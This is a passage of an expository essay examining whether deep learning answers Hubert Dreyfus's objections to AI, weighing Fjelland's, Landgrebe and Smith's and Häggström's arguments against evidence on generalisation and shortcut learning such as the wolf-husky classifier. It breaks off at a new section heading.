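# Does deep learning escape Dreyfus's objections? Fjelland's argument and the evidence on unfamiliar situations

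## Dreyfus's objections and how neural networks learn

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from the 1960s on, that a digital computer following hand-written rules could not match ordinary human intelligence. Today's strongest AI systems learn from examples instead, and philosophers disagree about whether his objections still apply. Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher, argued in 2020 that they do, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, therefore remains out of reach.

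### The programs Dreyfus attacked

Artificial intelligence began as a field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and for about three decades most of its researchers shared a view of intelligence that Philip Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, calls symbolic AI. On this view, an intelligent system takes in information, stores it as symbols, much as a sentence stores it in words, and turns those symbols into others by formal rules, which depend only on a symbol's form and never on its meaning. For example, a logic program might contain the rule that "A and B" may become "A", whatever A and B mean.

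The early results looked good. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logic. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of possibilities a program has to try. That year, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

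A few years later Dreyfus, who was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), heard from his students that the AI laboratory there was making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to assess its own AI work. RAND released his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), over the objections of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus examined game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that each had followed much the same course, with some success on simple tasks and then a stall. For example, the chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960.

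His explanation was that programs did well where someone could state the whole problem in advance, and badly where a person relies on a sense of what matters. Some of his best evidence came from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written a program to model how people plan a proof. It set aside minor differences between formulas and dealt with the major ones first. But the three men had sorted its twelve operations by hand, eight as essential and four as inessential, and Dreyfus held that this sorting was the part that took insight. His forecasts were less accurate, at least on chess, where he expected programming to make only a little progress. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching huge numbers of positions.

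### Skill, relevance and the human world

Seven years after the RAND paper, Dreyfus (1972) gave reasons in *What Computers Can't Do* to expect the stalls to last. One concerns tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) had pointed out in *Tacit Knowing* that he knew how to ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. A rider may even be quite wrong about how they balance and still ride.

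Dreyfus gave a rule for riding a bicycle. To stay upright, a cyclist winds along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. He objected that this rule describes what a good rider achieves but not how she does it. No cyclist consciously steers by the formula, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that anyone does so unconsciously. According to Dreyfus, AI researchers had assumed that once they had a formula for an ability, they could reproduce the ability by running the formula on a computer.

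Alan Turing had already answered a version of this objection. He wrote that even if nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance, there may still be laws that describe what the person does. Dreyfus agreed that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry, and that a computer could in principle solve the equations. Such a computer would be simulating brain tissue, though, not reasoning about bicycles, and he thought the calculation hopelessly large. His concession leaves room for a program that contains no theory of the skill yet simulates far less than every molecule in the brain.

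Another objection concerns relevance. Dreyfus used the example of a bet on a horse race, which the philosopher Charles Taylor extended. A bettor normally goes by the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. He then reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother has died, and he bets against what those factors suggest. A computer might store the same fact and the general truth that people do less than their best after a bereavement, along with countless other facts, such as the election of the jockey's second cousin as dogcatcher. Whoever entered the truth about bereavement would be unlikely to have filed it under horse racing, since it bears on indefinitely many activities. A program that tests every fact about the jockey for its effect on the race never finishes, while one that rules out whole classes of fact beforehand will sometimes miss what an ordinary bettor would notice.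 Marvin Minsky, who led AI work at MIT, had guessed that a million facts, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence, but on Dreyfus's argument adding facts only makes the search harder.

Dreyfus argued that adding further rules to identify the situation, so that the program consults only the facts that matter in it, leads to the same difficulty. A knife has one significance at a meal, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. To identify the situation, the program must pick out some features of the scene as significant, but which features are significant depends on a wider situation, which the program needs another rule to recognise. The regress ends only when a programmer chooses the context, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did when they sorted their operations. Dreyfus held that people never start on the regress because they are always already in some situation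 and do not begin from bare facts. The argument is strong against a program that must determine significance by explicit rules, but much weaker against a system that responds to many features together without a rule for each. In 1972, however, Dreyfus could write that no technique existed besides the accumulation of facts.

Dreyfus, drawing on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, argues that people are already in a situation because their bodies, needs and culture organise the world from the start. They do not meet a neutral world and then add meaning to it. For example, a car's indicator is physically a flashing lamp, but drivers and pedestrians see that someone is about to turn. They see this because they live among roads and traffic rules and want to get home safely.

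Dreyfus thought that programmers would fail to supply what is missing by listing goals with priorities, because human needs are not definite enough to list. A person often feels a lack before knowing what would fill it, and finds out only when something does. Culture can also reshape even instinctive needs. He concluded that there was no reason to suppose that a world organised by human capacities "should be accessible by any other means". This is his least secure conclusion, because an account of how people find things significant does not by itself show that nothing else could. Dreyfus himself accepted that someone might build an artificial agent with a body, from parts sufficiently like ours.

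### From following rules to seeing what to do

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus also offered an account of what skilled people do if they are not following rules. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), based on research for the US Air Force, they argued that beginners depend on general rules and experts on their experience of particular cases. Learners therefore move from the abstract to the concrete, the reverse of the usual view.

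The brothers changed the names of the stages over the years. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) summarises a later version, using chess as an example. The novice learns a fixed value for each piece, whatever its position, and a rule: exchange pieces whenever you capture more value than you lose. A stronger opponent can exploit this rule with a sacrifice. The advanced beginner has seen enough games to recognise a weakened king's side, though nobody has given her an exact definition of one, and can follow maxims such as "attack a weakened king's side". The competent player recognises so many features that she cannot weigh them all, so she picks a plan, perhaps an attack on the king, and disregards whatever does not bear on it. The choice is hers and may go badly, and Stuart Dreyfus thinks that nobody gets further without taking such failures to heart. A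 proficient player, of master strength, sees at once that the position calls for an attack but still has to calculate how to carry it out. The expert, a grandmaster, also sees at once which move to make.

The brothers tested the last claim on Julio Kaplan, an international master. Kaplan played a series of games at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The result makes it unlikely that Kaplan was consciously calculating his moves, but it does not rule out unconscious calculation, and a test of one player is weak evidence.

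In a 1972 experiment that the brothers cited in their Air Force research, people solved a logical problem more often when its content was familiar. Twenty-four people had to say which of four envelopes they needed to turn over to check the rule that a sealed letter carries a fivepenny stamp. Twenty-two correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a fourpenny stamp. Only seven of the twenty-four solved the same problem in arbitrary symbols. A symbolic program would solve both versions equally easily, since their form is identical. The result is evidence against formal rules as a model of how most people reason, though it leaves open what they do instead.

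According to Stuart Dreyfus, experts see at once what to do where they have long practice, but in an unfamiliar situation they calculate, much as beginners do.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. Deep learning means using networks with many layers.

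*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes the standard way to train a neural network. The designer decides how to represent situations as numbers and collects examples that pair an input with the correct output. A learning rule then changes the weights until the network's outputs are correct or nearly correct.

A single weight can illustrate the rule. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w, which starts at 1, and an example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The network gives 2. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here (2w − 6)², which comes to 16. The slope of this error with respect to w is 4(2w − 6), or −16. Because the slope is negative, raising w will lower the error. The training program therefore subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from the weight, which moves w from 1 to 2.6. The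 same input now gives 5.2, and the error has fallen to 0.64. Large networks have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for all of them together, but the step is the same, and the program repeats it over many examples. The goal is generalisation, which means giving suitable answers to cases that were not among the examples.

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, using the word that actually comes next as the correct output. The lower the probability the network gave that word, the larger the error.

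Nobody in this procedure writes down how to recognise a face or choose a chess move. The trainers supply examples, and the know-how ends up in the network's weights, where even the trainers cannot simply read it off as a set of rules. The computer still follows exact instructions, but they are instructions for multiplying and adding and contain no theory of faces or chess. Dreyfus's concession to Turing had left room for this. The Dreyfus brothers wrote in 1992 that their model of skill "cried out for connectionist implementation", using the name then current for work on neural networks. So people's inability to put a skill into words is no longer a reason to think that a computer cannot acquire it.

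The other objections are harder to answer. A network needs no list of facts and no rule for searching one, because its weights determine which features of the input affect the output. But training favours any feature that lowers the error on the examples, whether or not a person would call it relevant. The Dreyfus brothers therefore doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Training also does not give a network needs or a culture, except to the extent that the examples contain traces of people's needs and culture.

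### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

How well a network generalises depends on where the new cases come from. Its training examples come from the training distribution, which is the range of cases and how often each occurs. A case is out-of-distribution when it is very rare in that distribution or absent from it.

A postal service might train a network to read handwritten numerals from photographs of envelopes addressed by people who grew up in the United States. Tomorrow's mail will contain a 7 that nobody has ever written in exactly that way, but it is an instance of a familiar kind, because the training examples include thousands of American 7s, some slanting and some smudged. A 7 with a bar across the stem, as many Europeans write it, is much rarer in the examples, and the network may take it for another numeral. The Arabic-script numeral for seven, which looks like a V, is a new kind of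 case. No example labeled as a seven looks like it, and the network will still answer with one of the ten digits because it can't give any other answer. A person who had never seen the sign might notice that the whole address is in a foreign script and ask someone.

Whether a case is out-of-distribution depends on the data the network was trained on. The barred 7 would be an ordinary case for a network trained on letters from Marseille. The boundary is also not sharp, because rarity comes in degrees and it is often unclear whether a difference makes a case a new kind or only a new instance of a familiar kind.

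The Dreyfus brothers made a similar distinction about human skill. Business people, surgeons and teachers mostly meet situations that are "hardly novel, yet not identical" with earlier ones, and they cope without working anything out. In entirely novel situations they go back to reasoning step by step from what they know of the field. The postal network has no such second method. It can read new envelopes from the same mail almost perfectly, but that accuracy is a poor guide to how it will read the barred 7 or the Arabic 7.

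## Fjelland's argument, step by step

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, accepts that neural networks have changed the debate and still concludes that Dreyfus was right. He contrasts AGI with narrow AI, a system for one task or area, and holds that advances in narrow AI are not advances in AGI. He leaves aside whether a computer could have a mind and asks only whether it could have abilities as general as a person's. He does not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

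1. Much of human knowledge is tacit, so nobody can write all of it into a program as rules.
2. A neural network can acquire tacit knowledge from examples, but only within an idealised world like the one that mathematical science describes.
3. Human-like intelligence also requires knowledge of causes and an understanding of situations in the everyday human world.
4. Only a being with a body, a childhood and a culture can have that knowledge and understanding.
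5. Computers have no body, childhood or culture.
6. So computers cannot have human-like general intelligence, and more time and better technology will not change that.

Fjelland calls AGI impossible in principle, but he argues only that computers will never be intelligent in the human way as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. The argument would not apply to a machine that did all three. He rules out general intelligence in a machine that only receives data and returns results.

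### What a network can learn

Dreyfus based much of his case on tacit knowledge. Fjelland concedes part of that case because of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Strong Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape". DeepMind's engineers trained AlphaGo on 150,000 games between competent players and then had it play repeatedly against earlier versions of itself, so they did not have to define good shape. Fjelland concludes that computers can handle know-how that nobody has put into words.

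He then limits the concession by arguing, following the philosopher Edmund Husserl, that a network's tacit knowledge belongs to the "world of science". Galileo said that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics, and many later thinkers took the mathematical description to be the real world. Pierre-Simon Laplace went furthest, claiming that anyone who knew the complete state of the universe at one moment could calculate every earlier and later state. Husserl objected that science itself depends on the lifeworld, his word for the everyday world of people, things and purposes. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, relied on Albert Michelson's experiments, which required people who could handle instruments, read scales and talk to colleagues.

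Go fits the world of science well, since the rules and the position of the stones describe the whole game. But Fjelland needs the limit to hold for everything a network learns. He argues that it does because people select the data, usually with some model in mind, and the data are only numbers. One of his own examples counts against this. He writes that people tell cats from dogs mostly by tacit knowledge, which they learn from examples and counter-examples, and that the same applies to neural networks. Cats belong to the lifeworld and are not mathematical idealisations, even though pictures of them reach the network as numbers. Fjelland could reply that the network knows only patterns in pictures and nothing of cats as people live with them. That may be true, but it is a claim about how the network tells cats from dogs and doesn't limit what a network can learn to do.

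### Causes and situations

Fjelland thinks that knowledge of causes takes more than data. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but if A causes B, then B does not cause A. Finding out which is the cause requires intervention, which means changing one thing on purpose to see what else changes. Fjelland argues that computers cannot intervene because they have no body. The computer scientist Judea Pearl instead blames their lack of a model of reality, but Fjelland replies that nobody has such a model, since any model shows only simplified aspects of the world.

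Fjelland makes a similar case about understanding people. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that if emotions and desires are biochemical algorithms, computers could learn to read them better than any human can. Fjelland answers that people understand each other by putting themselves in the other's shoes, not by examining the chemistry of the other's brain, and that this requires knowing the other's circumstances. His example is a psychiatrist whose patients turn out to be prisoners in a concentration camp.

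He also argues that Harari's view undermines itself. If the view is only the output of chemical algorithms, he asks, how can it be true? This is a poor argument. A pocket calculator's answer to 7 × 8 is only the output of its circuits, and 56 is still correct. The point about shared experience is better, but it describes how people usually come to understand one another. Fjelland offers little to show that there is no other way, and Dreyfus left the same gap. The gap has mattered more since 2020, because developers now train language models on an enormous amount of what people have written about their lives.

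### Judgement in unfamiliar situations

The claim that computers fail at judgement in genuinely novel situations is a natural reading of Fjelland, but not his wording. It combines three remarks from different parts of his article.

One of Fjelland's three remarks is about prudence, his word for what Aristotle called phronesis, the ability to make the right decision in a particular situation. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had argued that no algorithm could supply it. Fjelland reports this with approval, though he says his own arguments differ slightly. He also says that DeepMind's game-playing systems could not adapt to even tiny changes in their environment. Third, he claims that computers have no access to the lifeworld.

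The reading is fair, because the everyday world keeps changing and producing situations that nobody has prepared for. It also makes his view testable. But Fjelland does not say how unfamiliar a situation has to be, or whether he means a new instance of a familiar kind or a new kind. His own tradition does not give people a great advantage with new kinds, since the Dreyfus brothers hold that even experts lose their intuition in such situations. Fjelland also grants that we cannot fully understand people whose situation is very different from anything we have lived through.

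### The systems he had in view

Few of Fjelland's examples are neural networks. He begins with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which followed explicit rules. Deep Blue is a more interesting case than he allows because it also used 700,000 stored games between grandmasters, as Martin and Williams (2025) describe in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*. When a position from one of those games came up, the program gave certain moves a bonus based on how often grandmasters had chosen them, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. Sometimes it played the favoured move without searching ahead.

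Dreyfus had not allowed for this. According to Martin and Williams, he thought that a chess program would have to search every line of play, find a mathematical shortcut or use rules of thumb that experts could state. Deep Blue also drew on what experts had done, including moves they might not have been able to explain. So even a program made of explicit rules can use some tacit knowledge, provided that skilled people have left a record of their choices. Martin and Williams think that ChatGPT does the same on a much larger scale, and that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique to account for it.

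Fjelland's next example is Watson, which beat the two best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 with 200 million pages of text in its memory. IBM built it before deep learning came into wide use, and it worked mainly by searching text and scoring candidate answers. Its later troubles in medicine, which Fjelland also cites, are therefore weak evidence about neural networks.

Fjelland's only first-hand test was of Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize five times. The prize is awarded annually to the most human-like program. He asked Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered more or less correctly and added that the question was dumb. When he asked why, it changed the subject, then claimed to have forgotten the question, and then asked why it existed. Fjelland writes that any child could have explained, and that computers fail because they are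 not in the world.

A simpler explanation for Mitsuku's failure to say why the question was dumb is that, most likely, nobody had written a suitable reply. ICONIQ's *About Kuki's Design and Technical Implementation*, the maker's own account of the program under its later name, describes a system that works mainly by rules, with replies that people wrote in advance. Machine learning helps to analyse what the user types, but ICONIQ was testing replies generated by deep learning only privately. Dreyfus attacked this kind of system in 1972, and Mitsuku's failure confirms what he said about such systems, but it leaves open what a network could learn from a very large number of conversations.

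Fjelland discusses AlphaGo, DeepMind's other game-playing programs, and a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures. The last two are evidence of weak generalisation, but they are a small sample. He also mentions that DeepMind lost 572 million dollars in 2018, which reflects the cost of research more than the limits of networks. He discusses no large language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-2 in February 2019. The journal accepted his article on 7 May 2020, and later that month OpenAI announced GPT-3, whose fluency made language models the main test of his argument.

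He did make one prediction that could be tested on such models. He wrote that computers cannot pass the Turing test because they are not in the world. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and has to decide which is which. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of their AI textbook, give Turing's own standard as fooling 30% of questioners in a five-minute conversation. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that judges in a March 2025 test took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

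The prediction was wrong. This also weakens the reason he gave for it, because GPT-4.5, like Mitsuku, had no body or childhood. Fjelland could still argue that a typed conversation is too narrow a test of practical judgement, but in 2020 he treated it as a test that only someone living in the world could pass.

### Failing, succeeding differently, and not counting

Fjelland's conclusion can mean three different things, and he does not always distinguish them. He may be predicting that machines will fail at certain tasks. Evidence can test this prediction if he names the tasks, as it did with the Turing test. It cannot test the vaguer prediction that machines will always fail at something, because after every success a critic can point to another task.

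He may mean instead that machines can succeed, but not in the way humans do. A high score does not settle this, since two methods can give the same answers on ordinary cases. Researchers can still find evidence by looking for cases where the methods would disagree, or by examining what goes on inside the network. For example, a program that recognises wolves by the snow around them and a person who recognises them by their faces will disagree about a husky in a snowfield. This matters in practice because a system that reaches the right answers by a different method may go wrong where a person would not.

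Or he may mean that whatever a machine does will not count as intelligence. No experiment can decide this, because the disagreement is about how to use a word. Russell and Norvig point out that English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and that this makes no difference to naval engineers. They also note that chemists accept artificial urea as urea because it has the right properties, whereas an artificial Picasso is not a Picasso however good it looks. They think there is no settled convention yet for artificial minds. Chen and colleagues hold that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent systems already exist. Someone could agree with them about everything these systems do and still refuse to call it intelligence.

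Fjelland's definitions commit him to predicting that computers will fail at some tasks, because he defines AGI by the generality of human intelligence and says that a system could have it without having a mind. But his claim that computers have no understanding seems to be about how they work or what the word "understanding" means, and a computer's success at a task would not be evidence against that claim.

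### The reply that Dreyfus attacked only old programs

Russell and Norvig, writing in the early 2000s, thought Dreyfus had a good case against one way of programming computers, but not against computers as such. They joked that he could have named his book *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*, though fewer people would have noticed it. (First-order logic is a formal language for stating facts and general rules.) They also complained that Dreyfus never explained how a grandmaster comes to think of the right move.

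Russell and Norvig thought that AI researchers had already dealt with the problems the Dreyfus brothers raised about neural networks, some completely and others only in part. For example, the brothers had said that a network needs a human trainer to supply the correct outputs, but by then there were methods that learn without one. Russell and Norvig were less confident that researchers had dealt with another of the brothers' objections, that a network cannot generalise well without background knowledge. Existing methods could use such knowledge only if someone stated it explicitly, and Russell and Norvig thought that networks needed a serious redesign.

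Their joke is a good answer to the argument from rules, but not to the argument that intelligence needs a body and a culture.

Fjelland quotes the joke in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). He grants that ChatGPT and GPT-4 are impressive but writes that they have the weaknesses Dreyfus pointed out fifty years earlier. He illustrates this with pauses in conversation. How long a speaker should wait depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals. It also depends on the people's feelings and social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone.

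This illustrates Dreyfus's point about situations well, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT. Fjelland took it from a 2022 book published some months before ChatGPT's release, and he does not report any test of either system. He anticipates the objection that nobody talks to a chatbot face to face, and replies that chatbots have a more basic defect. He argues that because a computer is not in the world, it cannot tell an object from a representation of the object, so chatbots will always be unreliable. To test that claim, we would need to know how unreliable he means, since people are unreliable too.

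### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Fjelland took the pauses from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. He endorses the book's argument against AGI and says it shows that Dreyfus was basically right. But he disagrees with the title, because he fears that people who rely on machines will lose their own skills.

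Landgrebe and Smith first made the argument about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they reasoned that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and so no program that implements one. AGI would require such a program, so they concluded that AGI is impossible. The book extends this argument to all of human intelligence. They argue that the brain is a complex system, meaning that its parts and boundaries change over time, its behaviour depends on its surroundings, and small initial differences can lead to large ones later. Since computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can model a complex system completely, they conclude that no computer can match human intelligence.

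The newest version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), relies on the mathematical concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Across many players, the average grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss turn 100 euros into 150 and then into 90. In the long run, a typical player loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949.

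Landgrebe and Smith connect this with how networks learn. Training lowers the average error on the examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where n is the number of examples, f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the correct output and ℓ a measure of the error. This average is a reliable estimate of the error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life does not follow a single distribution, so even an excellent record does not guarantee that a network will perform well in the future.

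The gamble does little to support this. Its odds never change, so a program could learn them to any accuracy from enough past rounds, and Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems. For a learning system, the important question is whether the distribution changes. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee no longer holds when it does, but a system can still do well without one, just as a surgeon can treat her next patient well though nobody can guarantee that her training has prepared her.

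The next step is weak, because a machine might perform as well as a brain even if nobody can model the brain completely. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds the missing premise in Landgrebe and Smith's book, which is that the only way to build human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, replies that an AGI only has to come within the range of human ability, by whatever method. Landgrebe and Smith ask self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable either, and by the same reasoning Rapaport asks whether the cars have fewer serious accidents.

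Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, presents the same difficulty as a dilemma. People cope with hurricanes, to the extent that they do, with the help of imperfect computer models. If imperfect models are enough for coping, an AI system does not need complete ones. If they are not enough, people do not cope with hurricanes either, and the comparison gives people no advantage over AI. He adds that copying one particular brain is a different project from building something equally intelligent. Similarly, scientists can model how hurricanes generally behave, even though nobody can forecast to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land.

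Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compared a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. But a partial forecast can still be more accurate than any person's guess about tomorrow's rain. Fjelland's position is harder to defend than theirs, because he wrote in 2020 that nobody can have a model of reality. If people act intelligently without such a model, its absence cannot be what prevents computers from doing the same.

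Landgrebe and Smith (2026) answer that the human brain responds suitably, without any preparation, to processes that no mathematics can model, and they call this intelligence. But they are also strict materialists, so they must hold that some physical process in the brain produces these responses, and it does so after limited experience and without a complete model of the world. They would have to show that no trained network could do something similar.

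Rapaport also doubts that Landgrebe and Smith have shown anything to be impossible. They offer no proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. They mostly show that existing mathematics cannot model complex systems, and they cite great physicists who doubted that any future mathematics would. In their 2026 paper, they narrow the claim further, granting that a computer could simulate a complex system if someone knew its equations and starting state. They object that nobody could obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. That is an argument against copying a brain particle by particle, which AI developers are not trying to do.

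In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that many well-known AI tests are unreliable, partly because the answers had ended up in the training data. They concede that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that better ones will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any paragraph that a user types to a chatbot is new. They presumably mean unfamiliar kinds of problem, and that prediction can be tested.

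### "Common sense" as a moving label

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, criticised a style of argument that Fjelland also uses, though he does not name Fjelland. In this style of argument, a sceptic points to something silly that an AI system has done, says that it lacks common sense, and concludes that AGI is a long way off. One of Häggström's examples is an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed a linesman's bald head. He posted the criticism on his blog in July 2021 and published it as a book chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (Häggström, 2022).

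Häggström thinks that "common sense" is usually just a label for whatever people still do better than AI. If so, AI will keep failing at common sense until AGI arrives, because of how people define AGI. These failures would look the same whether AGI were a year or a century away, so they cannot show that it is far off. He adds that a computer could equally point to chess and say that people lack common sense.

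Häggström's point weakens Fjelland's use of Mitsuku and the other failures, but not his main argument, because Fjelland also gives a reason to expect failure, which is that computers lack a body and a culture. However, this reason is not enough to predict which tasks a computer will fail at. When Fjelland did name one, a language model passed it within five years. Chen and colleagues complain of "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". A critic can avoid this charge by naming the task, and what would count as passing, before anyone has built the system.

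However, changing a test after a program passes it is sometimes justified. If a program passes a wolf-recognition test by detecting snow in the pictures, the test was a bad one, and it makes sense to remove the snow and test the program again.

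## How a network decides what counts as a similar case

Whether the postal network reads a barred 7 correctly depends on which training examples it treats as similar. The Dreyfus brothers made this problem central to their case against neural networks. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they began with a premise that every network designer accepted, which is that a network that has learned to give one output for many inputs should give the same output for further inputs of the same type. But the examples don't determine what the type is.

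Some questions on intelligence tests also have more than one defensible answer. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because each number is twice the one before. But 14 also fits, since the differences are then 2, 4 and 6. The examiner can mark 14 wrong only because most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable. When a network gives an answer that nobody expected, its designer may say that it has failed to generalise. The Dreyfus brothers replied that one could equally well say it had been using a different definition of the relevant type all along.

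Designers could try to avoid this by building networks that can learn only certain rules, so that enough examples eliminate all but one. The brothers thought this worked for toy problems. But in ordinary life, what counts as similar changes with the context, and a network restricted in this way has only the intelligence its designer put in for one context. They suggested that a network may need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as we do. They added that to learn from its own experience, without a trainer to supply the answers, it must also have needs, desires and emotions like ours and a humanlike body that can be injured.

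In 1992 Dreyfus and Dreyfus added that two networks could give the same answers on every training case and completely different answers on new ones. A network has so many adjustable weights that tens of thousands of correct examples do not determine them all, so its answers on new cases can depend on such details as its initial weights. Human experts learn from different cases in different orders and still tend to agree. The brothers argued that if no two networks generalise alike, there is little reason to trust any of them.

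### Two rules that fit the same pictures

Suppose someone trains a network to tell wolves from huskies on 100 photographs, 50 of each. Every wolf stands on snow and no husky does. The network might learn to answer "wolf" whenever there is snow in the picture, or whenever the animal has the face and build of a wolf. Either rule classifies all 100 photographs correctly.

If a new set of 100 photographs, again 50 of each animal, had snow behind half of the wolves and half of the huskies, the animal rule would still get all 100 right. The snow rule would be right about the 25 wolves on snow and the 25 huskies on bare ground, and wrong about the other 50.

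Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution of the new photographs. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 if rule f gives the wrong answer for a picture x whose correct label is y, and 0 if it gives the right one. The error of f under P is the average of ℓ over pictures drawn from P:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

For the two rules, this gives:

R_P(snow) = R_P(animal) = 0

R_Q(snow) = 1/2, but R_Q(animal) = 0

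The two rules have the same error under P, so lowering that error favours neither, even with a thousand more photographs of the same kind. A photograph of a wolf on grass would count against the snow rule, but a large network could still learn "snow, or this particular photograph". The 100 new pictures can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways (about 10³⁰), and for each, some rule gives those labels and fits every training picture. So the brothers were right that the examples do not determine the type. Something else in the training must favour one rule over another, and whether their pessimism is justified depends on whether it favours the rules people would choose.

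### The tank detector and the wolf classifier

The Dreyfus brothers illustrated their objection with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained an early network to spot tanks partly hidden behind trees, and it did well even on photographs they had kept out of training, but it failed on a new batch. Eventually someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

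The brothers called the tank story a "legend", and it probably never happened. Kaufman (2015) noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" when he retold the story in a book that same year, 1992. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions, shows that they disagree about whether the tanks are American or Soviet and whether the sun shines on the tanks or on the empty woods. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment.

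The story most likely began with a question from the audience at a conference in the 1960s. About half a century later, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk on a network trained to detect tanks and suggesting that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal, who worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs around then, recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the reports.

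Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built the wolf classifier that Fjelland cites to be faulty. They hand-picked 20 photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, then trained a simple statistical classifier on features from an early layer of a Google image network. On 60 other pictures, it labeled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

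Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME, their method for explaining a classifier's answers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case to show what affected the answer there. They showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The experiment is evidence that explanations help people find a fault, but it does not show how often such faults arise when nobody plants them.

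The same paper has a better example for Fjelland. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a widely used collection of old newsgroup posts. It got 94.0% right on posts held back from the collection, but only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would get about half. It had relied on clues such as author names and message headers. When they removed many of these clues and retrained it, its score fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. This classifier was not a neural network, so the problem isn't limited to networks.

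### Shortcuts that nobody planted

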